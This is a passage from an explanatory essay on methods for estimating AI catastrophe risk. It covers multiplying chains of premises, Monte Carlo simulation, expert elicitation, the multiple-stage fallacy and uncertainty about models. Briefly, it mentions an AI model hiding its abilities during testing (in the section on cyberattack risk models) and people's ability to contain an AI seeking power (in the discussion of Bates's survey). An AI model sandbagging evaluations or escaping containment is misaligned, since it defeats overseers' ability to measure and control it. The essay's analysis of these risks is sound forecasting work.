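He gives that second possibility as a reason to treat the 5% as a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, since one could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or a system that doesn't qualify as APS might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But the product is a lower bound only if the inputs are right. If they are too high, the risk could be well below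 5%.

He also isn't at all sure of the inputs. When he put in low-end and high-end values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Moderate inputs can produce a spread this wide. Six premises with equal probabilities multiply to 1% if each is 46%, to 5% if each is 61%, and to 40% if each is 86%.

He adds that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, that detailed pictures of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it. The six numbers are therefore mainly useful for finding where people disagree, and he invites readers to substitute their own. Open Philanthropy, the funder he worked for, later recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review the report and answer the same questions.

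### Where the inputs come from

Carlsmith's inputs are one person's judgement. Analysts of more familiar risks can also use past frequencies, measurements and panels of experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt these methods to AI and have applied them mainly to cyberattacks by criminals who use language models. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They break the chance of success into a chain of premises, such as that the attacker gets malicious code to run on the victim's computers and then gains administrator privileges.

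They start with the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, because they can base this on how often each step has succeeded in the past. To check their reviewing process, they falsified three of these estimates and gave them to a cybersecurity expert along with nine unaltered ones and the reasoning behind all twelve, warning him that some might be false. He objected to all three. For example, they had changed the chance of getting malicious code to run from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. This is mildly reassuring, but the test had only one reviewer and three false estimates, and about another of the false ones he said only that the estimates felt "a little high".

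Base rates help much less with an AI takeover, because there is no non-AI version of the event to start from. A forecaster can still look for base rates for individual premises. For the fifth premise, they might ask how often people have reined in a profitable technology after an accident. But there are few cases, and people will disagree about which are similar enough to count.

Murray and colleagues then use test results to estimate how much AI changes each number. A score on a test of hacking skill isn't a probability, so they ask experts to imagine a language model that reliably solves a certain test task, and everything easier, but mostly fails at anything harder. The experts estimate how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at this step if it had that model. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve. When a new model comes out, its test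 score places it on the curve, so the experts don't have to be asked again.

This makes every estimate depend on the tests. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model hides them, the estimates for all the steps will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that in a risk model that included this possibility, its probability would matter more than any other input.

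### Asking experts

To question the experts, they use a procedure called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate.

1. **Investigate.** Each expert receives the full risk model and the background evidence, and works alone to estimate every quantity and write down the reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers collect the estimates and point out where the experts disagree most. The experts then discuss their reasons, while experienced forecasters question them.
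3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second estimate. They don't have to agree, or even to change their minds.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates and show the experts the result.

If people make their own estimates before discussing them, a confident or senior colleague can't set everyone else's starting point. The discussion then lets people share facts that only one of them knew.

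For each quantity, the organisers ask experts, in order, for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. An expert might answer 20%, 60%, 35% and "80% confident". The aim is to reduce overconfidence by having experts consider how far off they could be before they settle on a number. In principle one can also check the answers for calibration, since ranges that experts are 80% confident in should contain the true value about 80% of the time. But this requires knowing the true values, and data on the harm AI has caused are still scarce.

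One risk model can also take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity, so Murray and colleagues tried having a language model play five cybersecurity specialists. When they gave it two tests of similar skills, its estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the language model is consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong.

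### Ranges in place of single numbers

Analysts combine ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values and records the result, usually thousands of times. This gives a distribution of results instead of a single product.

With only two possible values for each premise, we can work out the whole distribution without random numbers. Suppose a forecaster shares Carlsmith's estimates on average, but thinks that each premise has either a low or a high probability, and that the two are equally likely:

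| Premise | Low | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 2 | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 5 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 6 | 90% | 100% | 95% |

If the premises take their low or high values independently, there are 64 equally likely combinations, with products from 0.09% to 38%. The mean of the products is still 5.1%, but the median is 1.9%, and 40 of the 64 are below 3%, because one low value is enough to make a product small. If the fifth premise takes its low value, for instance, the product can't be more than 5.4% even if all the others are high. The 12 combinations that give more than 10% contribute 69% of the mean.

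So if the values are independent, widening the ranges lowers the median and leaves the mean alone. The mean does change if the values are connected. For two uncertain inputs x and y,

$$E[xy] = E[x]\,E[y] + \mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

where the covariance, Cov(x,y), is positive if x and y tend to be high together. Suppose that in the example either all six values are low or all six are high, perhaps because they all depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI. The average for each premise is the same as before, but the mean product is now 18.9%, more than three times as high.

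In that case the forecaster should not have multiplied the averages. If the first four premises have come true, the high values are almost certainly right, and the probability of the fifth is about 69%, not 40%. Correlations between the inputs can therefore affect the final credence far more than the width of the ranges does. Carlsmith also tried sampling his inputs from ranges, but warned that this missed some of the correlations.

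Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by drawing all the inputs for each simulation run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's answers stay together. They don't model the connection between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although they would expect more people to attack if attacks succeeded more often.

### A headline of 1.6%

The best-known simulation of this kind for AI catastrophe is in Alex Bates's 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He wrote it for a Future Fund contest that offered prizes for essays that changed the fund's mind about AI. The fund had put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is invented, and counted a fall to 3% as a major change.

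Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but he asked respondents to assume that AGI had arrived. He also added a question about whether people would deliberately give it a catastrophic task, so that he could set those cases aside. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. When he asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

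He then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one answer to each question at random, usually from different respondents, and multiplied the answers together. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which averages their logarithms, so results close to zero lower it a lot. He concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people had overestimated it because they reason badly about uncertain probabilities.

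He borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it in 2018 to explain why we see no sign of aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the galaxy would contain a million other civilisations or none. The average is half a million, but there is an even chance that we are alone, so an empty sky should not surprise anyone. Multiplying the average inputs is misleading here because it doesn't give the probability that the number is zero, which is what we want to know.

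### Whether a probability can have a probability

The main objection to Bates's headline arises because, with AI, the uncertain quantity is itself a probability. If someone is unsure which of several risks applies, the law of total probability gives their overall risk as a weighted arithmetic mean, not the median or the geometric mean.

Take someone with a credence of 0.9 that we live in a safe world, where the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and 0.1 that we live in a dangerous one, where it is 50%. The median risk is 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%, by coincidence the same as the headline. But the person's credence in a catastrophe should be

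$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.059$$

To see why, imagine 1,000 separate planets in this position. About 900 are safe, and 9 of those have a catastrophe. The other 100 are dangerous, and 50 of those have one. That makes 59 catastrophes, so a forecaster who gave every planet a 5.9% chance would be well calibrated. A forecaster who gave every planet 1.6% would have predicted only 16. The 5.9% forecast also has the best expected Brier score of any single forecast for all the planets, 0.0555 compared with 0.0574 for 1.6%.

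The same applies to the survey. Because Bates draws the answers independently, the mean of his simulated results should be close to the product of the average answers, 18.7%, though he gives a looser figure of perhaps 15%. The simulation shows that the results are very unequal, but that is no reason for someone with a credence of 18.7% to lower it.

The median also depends on whether the chain of conditions leads to catastrophe or to survival. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and the chance of each is independently equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The mean risk is 25% and the median is 9%. If instead survival requires two things to go right, with the same doubts about each, the mean risk is 75% and the median is 91%. Doubt about the inputs seems reassuring in the first case and alarming in the second, which suggests that such doubt is not in itself a reason for reassurance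 or alarm.

A range of credences about a coin's bias makes sense because the bias is a fact about the coin. The cyberattack model is similar. Murray and colleagues ask about the average success rate over many attempts, and their ranges reflect uncertainty about that rate. But if one survey respondent puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10% and another puts it at 90%, these are two opinions about the same world. A simulated "world" that randomly mixes their answers needn't correspond to any possible world, or to what anyone believes.

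Mixing different people's answers can also change the mean. If a pessimist gives 90% to each of two premises and an optimist gives 10% to each, their own products are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. If a computer instead picks each answer at random from either person, the mean drops to 25%, because half the time it multiplies a 90% by a 10%. Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle" when inputs are correlated.

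In partial reply, he argues that readers shouldn't dwell on the 1.6%, because any single number hides what a decision-maker needs to know, since high-risk and low-risk worlds call for different policies. He therefore wants funders to spend much more on finding out which kind of world we live in.

This is a good point, and it doesn't require objective chances. "The risk is 50%" can mean that the person's credence would be 50% after learning the answer to a specific question, such as whether today's safety methods will work on much more capable systems. The distribution then describes where their credence might move. But the person has to name the question, because different questions split the same credence differently. If the question is whether the catastrophe happens, the 5.9% becomes a 5.9% chance of learning that the risk is 100% and a 94.1% chance of learning that it is zero. The median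 is then zero, but that isn't reassuring, because the person's overall credence in catastrophe is still 5.9%. "We probably live in a low-risk world" therefore means very little until someone specifies what distinguishes a low-risk world from the others.

Bates does suggest one good candidate for a crux, which is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. His respondents gave an average probability of 57% to the premise that they couldn't, and the self-described experts among them averaged 76%. Putting the experts' 76% into the full group's chain raises its product from 18.7% to 24.9%, which closes a little over half the gap with the experts' product of 29.6%. Bates thinks the difference over containment explains almost all of that gap. His averages don't support that, but they do make containment the biggest single source of disagreement between the groups.

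## Whether multiplying premises makes the answer too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thinks people shouldn't estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its premises. If you list enough stages an outcome must pass through and give each a moderate probability, the product will be small, even for things that go on to happen. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. If he is right, Carlsmith's 5% may be low mainly because he used six premises instead of two.

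### Six stages for Donald Trump

The usual example is the election forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through: an early "free-for-all", heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an "endgame" at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%.

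By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver had given him a 50% chance at each of the last two stages, which implied 25%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an online article on Yudkowsky's argument, says Silver's mistake was to put those chances so low given that Trump had already won the first four stages. It doesn't fault him for being surprised by Trump, since many people were. The market price roughly fits an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention.

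Putting those two figures into Silver's chain raises the total to 4.5%. The web post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver writing in May 2016 that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach 12%, within that range, the first four stages would also have to rise from 50% to about 64% each. By Silver's later standard, then, his figures for the first four stages and for the last two each made his answer too low by a factor of nearly three.

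It isn't clear that multiplying caused the error, since someone who had already decided that Trump would fade could have said 2% without listing any stages. Morris (2016) reports that Silver had also compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two flimsy candidates from an earlier race. In early January 2016, Silver still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* highlights his admission that he hadn't based the early forecasts on a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argues that clear signs had long pointed to Trump and that Silver went beyond the data.

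### How a chain goes wrong

Yudkowsky's charge combines several claims, and each can be true without the others.

One reason multiplying premises can make the answer too low is that people avoid extreme probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Suppose an outcome is 90% likely and has ten stages, each about 99% likely. A forecaster who never goes above 90% will put the outcome at 35% at most. Small errors also build up. If each of six premises is estimated at nine-tenths of its proper value, the product is 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its proper value.

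If six premises are each estimated a tenth too high, their product is 1.77 times the right value, so the claim that multiplying makes the answer too low needs a reason to expect the estimates to be too low. Avoiding extreme probabilities is such a reason only if most of the premises are more likely than not. Suppose a forecaster's estimates all lie a fifth of the way from the right answer towards 50%. This forecaster gives 82% to a premise that should get 90%, and 10.8% to one that should get 1%. For a chain with five premises at 90% and one at 1%, the right product is 0.6%, but the forecaster's is 4%, nearly seven times as high.

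Another claim is that people don't update enough on the earlier stages when estimating later ones. Two independent premises with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of 0.25. But if the second has a probability of 0.9 given the first, the joint probability is 0.45. Few people would make this mistake with a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, where the chance of ten heads in a row is one half because the first toss determines the rest.

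The mistake is harder to notice when passing the earlier stages makes passing the later ones more likely but not certain. Imagine a forecaster in 2015 who thought there was a one-in-three chance that Trump had lasting support, and that he would have a 90% chance of passing each stage if he did and a 30% chance if he didn't. For any single stage alone, this forecaster should say 50%, as Silver did. But a candidate who has passed four stages almost certainly has lasting support, so his chance of passing the fifth is 89%. His chance of passing all six is 18%, not the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six 50% estimates.

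Silver knew about conditional probability, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy* suggests that people update less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. This explanation is plausible, but the article offers it as a guess and cites no experiment.

A forecaster can avoid some of this by estimating the dependence directly. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of getting people to judge how strongly two quantities are related, and simply asking for a correlation was the most accurate. For two premises A and B with correlation r,

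$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)P(B) + r\sqrt{P(A)(1-P(A))\,P(B)(1-P(B))}$$

If two premises each have a probability of 0.5 and the correlation between them is r, the probability that both are true is 0.25 + 0.25r. A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.45. For a longer chain, correlations between pairs aren't enough to calculate the probability that all the premises are true, because a premise may depend on several earlier ones together.

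People may also overlook other routes to the outcome. Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention, so he didn't have to get through Silver's sixth stage. Dropping that stage doubles the answer to 3.1%. Carlsmith allowed for other routes, but added only a percentage point or two.

Finally, a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to list more stages. Kaufman replies to this objection in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, because Yudkowsky had attacked his staged estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman says he wanted it to work, and had decided before building his model how high the probability must be for him to sign up. He thinks going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. He also points out that Yudkowsky gives only two examples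 of the method failing, Silver's estimate and Kaufman's. Only Silver's is a known failure, because nobody yet knows how the cryonics forecast will turn out.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

A well-known AI forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), also multiplies a long chain of premises. It estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, defined as under $25 an hour.

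| Step (by 2043) | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
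| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

They anticipate this objection, writing that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" and asking whether they have missed parallel routes or failed to condition on earlier steps. They say they have done neither. Their steps don't assume a particular kind of algorithm, and several of their figures would be different without the conditions. If AI can already do most human work, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster than today. They also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war, as governments and rival countries react, so conditioning lowers some of their figures. In Trump's case, it would only have raised Silver's.

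To raise the answer from 0.4% to 10%, the geometric mean of the step probabilities would have to rise from 58% to 79%. If every step were a tenth too low, correcting them all would raise the answer to only 1.1%. So a slight reluctance to use high numbers can't account for the gap between 0.4% and the contest judges' range of about 10% to 45%. To explain that gap, at least one of the lower step probabilities would have to be badly wrong.

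Several steps look much more likely in December 2026 than they did in 2023. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On learning, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a test made of unfamiliar environments. People could solve all of them, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On chips and power, five American companies had committed more than $3 trillion by October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*.

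Pressure for regulation has grown too, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. But the legislation that Dario Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such delays would matter little to a deadline in 2043. The recent advances are mostly in work done on computers, so they are weaker evidence about robots.

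Setting the steps on algorithms, learning, and chips and power to 100% raises the total only to 3.6%, mostly because the step on cost has a probability of 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expect hardware to improve by no more than a factor of about 100, so better software would have to provide the remaining factor of 1,000. They give an 80% chance that the computation AI needs will be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. A bell curve (on a logarithmic scale) that fits this judgement gives a 17% chance that AI will need less than a thousandth of the brain's computation, which is close to their 16%.

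Anyone who raises the steps that have gone well should also revise that figure. The systems that now do a day's programming use far less computation than this estimate for a brain, which is some evidence that the rest of human work may also need less. If the cost step rose to 60% and robots to 80%, the total would be 18%. The 60% and 80% are only illustrative, but the 0.4% now looks much too low, and the answer depends mainly on the cost step.

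### What a single question can hide

In response to the objection that his estimate has too many stages, Carlsmith argues that a holistic estimate can hide how many things have to happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

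This is the conjunction fallacy, which means judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. An invasion explains why relations would break down, which makes a better story, but an invasion followed by a breakdown can't be more likely than a breakdown for any reason. A vivid account of an AI takeover may have the same effect on someone who judges it as a whole. Estimating each step separately at least makes them notice that every added event also has to happen.

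Listing alternatives can inflate an estimate too. According to support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge the probability of a description rather than the event itself, so an event seems more likely when its description names more of the possibilities. This is called the unpacking effect. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a given cause. The average answer for "natural causes" was 58%. Other students gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

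Someone who gives each of ten independent routes to an AI catastrophe a 3% chance will get a total of 26%, and may never check whether that total is believable. The same thing can happen when a forecaster treats survival as a chain. If humanity survives only by avoiding ten separate dangers, and the forecaster gives each success 90%, the chance of survival is 35% and the chance of catastrophe is 65%. If the right figure for each success was 99%, the chance of catastrophe should have been about 10%. In this case, multiplying stages made the chance of survival too low, and therefore the chance of catastrophe too high.

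### The pull towards equal shares

Both effects are related to a broader one called partition dependence, in which judged probabilities depend on which categories the question lists. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, think people start by giving each listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the effect for both separate events and ranges of a quantity. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

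A related set of experiments, which Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003, gives an idea of its size. They changed only the wording of a question. "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. "The hottest day of next week will be Sunday" suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of the experiments with 603 Americans, whom they assigned at random to one wording or the other. The average answers were:

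| Event | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests more | Equal shares under each wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 32% | 27% | 50% and 14% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 28% | 25% | 50% and 14% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 57% | 67% | 50% and 71% |
| A certain applicant gets a job offered to 10 in 100 | 60% | 48% | 50% and 10% |
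| IBM's share price rises the most of 30 companies | 20% | 18% | 50% and 3% |

All the differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the one for IBM is small enough to be due to chance and the one for lacrosse is borderline. The effects were smaller than in 2003, when the samples had between 42 and 144 people. In one of the original experiments, 23% of people chose a bet on General Motors' shares over a sure $10 when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% did when it suggested thirty. In the replication, which used IBM, the figures were 21% and 24%, which is no evidence of an effect.

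Money doesn't reliably remove the bias, however. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann et al., 2013) reports it in experimental markets, including some on basketball and World Cup football that ran for several weeks. The paper also reports signs of it in real betting on horse races and economic statistics.

A simple model treats a judged probability as a mixture of what the person would otherwise believe, p, and an equal share of the n categories:

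$$\text{judged probability} = (1 - w)\,p + \frac{w}{n}$$

*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* uses a similar mixture to estimate and correct biases in expert surveys, adding terms for the influence of a person's earlier answers. If everyone in the replication saw the possibilities that the wording suggested, the differences in the table imply values of w from 0.04 for IBM to 0.47 for the weekday, averaging about 0.2.

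Suppose an expert's underlying credence in an AI catastrophe is 5%, and w is 0.2. If the survey offers only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the expert will answer 14%. If it offers one kind of catastrophe and four kinds of good outcome, the answer will be 8%. With four kinds of catastrophe and one good outcome, the answers for catastrophe will add up to 20%. The effect could well be larger for AI risk, since it grows when experts know less.

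A premise is also a question with two categories, so the model explains why people's answers to premises might drift towards 50%. But the drift affects a holistic yes-or-no question too. The next table shows what someone with w = 0.2 would say about two outcomes after dividing each into equally likely premises:

| Number of premises | Right answer 53% | Right answer 5.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 4.1% |
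| 3 | 42% | 6.3% |
| 1 (holistic) | 53% | 14% |

Yudkowsky's advice not to multiply is correct for the likely outcome, where multiplying six premises nearly halves the answer. For the unlikely outcome, multiplying the six premises gives a fairly close answer, while the holistic estimate is almost three times too high.

### Finding the error in a particular estimate

Multiplying premises is most likely to make the answer too low when a chain has many steps that are each very likely, when the steps share a cause that the forecaster hasn't allowed for, or when some steps aren't necessary for the outcome. A forecaster can run a few checks before deciding that an estimate has one of these faults.

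Estimating the complement means also estimating the probability that the outcome doesn't happen, then checking whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. This does little good one premise at a time. Ding and Feldman asked people how likely each event was to happen and how likely it was not to, and the average answers added up to about 100% in nine of ten cases, even where the wording had shifted both. The check works better on the whole outcome. If each of the seventeen main candidates for the Republican nomination in 2015 had faced six stages with a 50% chance of passing each, their chances of winning would have added up to only 27%, although somebody had to win. For AI, a forecaster could list what has to go right for people to stay in control, multiply those probabilities, and compare the result with the estimate from the chain of premises for catastrophe.

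Another check is to merge or split some premises and estimate again. Someone whose estimates are consistent would get the same product each time. If the product falls as the number of premises grows, it depends partly on how many premises were used, though the last table shows that the version with the fewest premises isn't always the most accurate.

One can also assume the bias exists and correct for it. If Carlsmith's first five probabilities had drifted a fifth of the way towards 50%, undoing this would raise some and lower others, and the product would rise only from 5.1% to 5.5%. The same correction to the ten steps of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gives about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the 16% for cost is left unchanged because it came from a calculation. I either leave uncorrected or set to 100% any probability too high to have drifted that far. Avoiding extremes therefore seems to have little effect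 on either estimate, while failing to update on the earlier steps could have a much larger one.

Comparing the product with a holistic estimate can reveal such a failure, but a gap between them doesn't show which is wrong. In Bates's survey, the direct answers were on average 4.5 percentage points higher than the product of the premises, and a drift towards 50% in those answers could explain a gap of that size.

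## Estimating uncertainty about the model

A forecaster can judge every premise well, multiply correctly and still be wrong because the argument left something out. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4% were both calculated on the assumption that the argument was sound. Ord and colleagues worked out how far doubt about an argument should change the resulting estimate, using as examples risks that scientists had calculated to be extremely small.

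### One in a billion

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the argument behind an estimate is sound. The catastrophe happens either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so P(X) is the sum of P(X and A) and P(X and not A). Writing each of these as a conditional probability gives

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

This is the combining formula with only two conditions. A safety report supplies only P(X | A), because no argument can fully include the chance that it is wrong.

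Suppose a report puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, and you think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. Even if it is flawed, you think the disaster is unlikely, and give that one in a thousand too. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so it would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

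The thousandfold increase depends on a guess about P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If you put that chance at one in a million, the total would be only two in a billion. Still, the example shows that nobody should quote the one-in-a-billion figure without a reason to think P(X | not A) is also tiny.

Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take such reports at face value, the risk is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still about a hundred times the report's figure. They also consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

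### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), they split it into three claims: that the background theory is adequate (T), that the model built from it is adequate (M), and that the calculations are correct (C). If calculation errors are equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate,

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

For an asteroid, the theory might be Newton's account of gravity. The model would specify the asteroid's position, speed and mass, and which other planets to include. The calculation turns these into a chance of impact.

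Each kind of failure has happened before. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from the rate at which it loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay also heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another treated its output as metric.

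The frequency of such failures is harder to estimate. Journals in a large medical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher still. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues use data from hospitals, where 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. They assume that risk analysts are more careful, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

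These rates are crude, because a nurse on a ward works under different conditions from a physicist with a year to check the algebra. They are good evidence that P(not A) is far above 1 in a billion, but they don't show whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50.

### The colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and have not destroyed the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

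The safety case contained a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year. The argument was unsound but its conclusion still held, which is some reason to think that P(X | not A) can be low when the flaw is the kind that experts can fix.

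Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create black holes that could consume the Earth. A 2008 safety analysis gave three arguments against this, and the black holes would be dangerous only if all three failed. First, several different theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. Second, if they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have become trapped in the Earth long ago without harming it. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

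Ord and colleagues still thought the analysis shouldn't settle the question. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then the chance of a flaw in the analysis multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is little evidence for either side, because both thought that outcome by far the most likely.

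### When the estimate isn't tiny

Estimates of AI risk are often a few per cent or more, and this changes what doubt does to them. Rearranging the formula gives

$$P(X) - P(X \mid A) = P(\text{not } A)\,[\,P(X \mid \text{not } A) - P(X \mid A)\,]$$

The left side is how much doubt about A changes the estimate. When P(X | A) is one in a billion, nearly any value of P(X | not A) is higher, so doubt almost always raises the estimate. When P(X | A) is 5%, doubt can raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

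Take a forecaster who thinks an argument like Carlsmith's has a 60% chance of being sound, and that the risk is 5% if it is:

| Risk if the argument is unsound | Overall risk | Share that comes from the unsound case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 12% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40% |
| 20% | 11.0% | 73% |
| 50% | 23.0% | 87% |

The forecaster may have spent months estimating the 5%, but doubling it would add only 3 percentage points to the final estimate. Varying the numbers in the first column, which few people publish, changes the final estimate by up to 20 points.

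To estimate that column, the forecaster should ask what they would believe on learning that the argument had failed, and the answer depends on how it failed. If Carlsmith had made a mistake in multiplying six numbers, someone could redo the sum in a minute. If his model is too narrow and catastrophe can come without all six premises, the risk is higher than 5%. If the theory that capable planners tend to seek power is wrong, the risk is lower. Suppose the 40% doubt consists of a 15% chance that the model is too narrow, with a 25% risk in that case, and a 25% chance that the theory is wrong, with a 1% risk. The overall risk is then

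$$0.60 \times 5\% + 0.15 \times 25\% + 0.25 \times 1\% = 7\%$$

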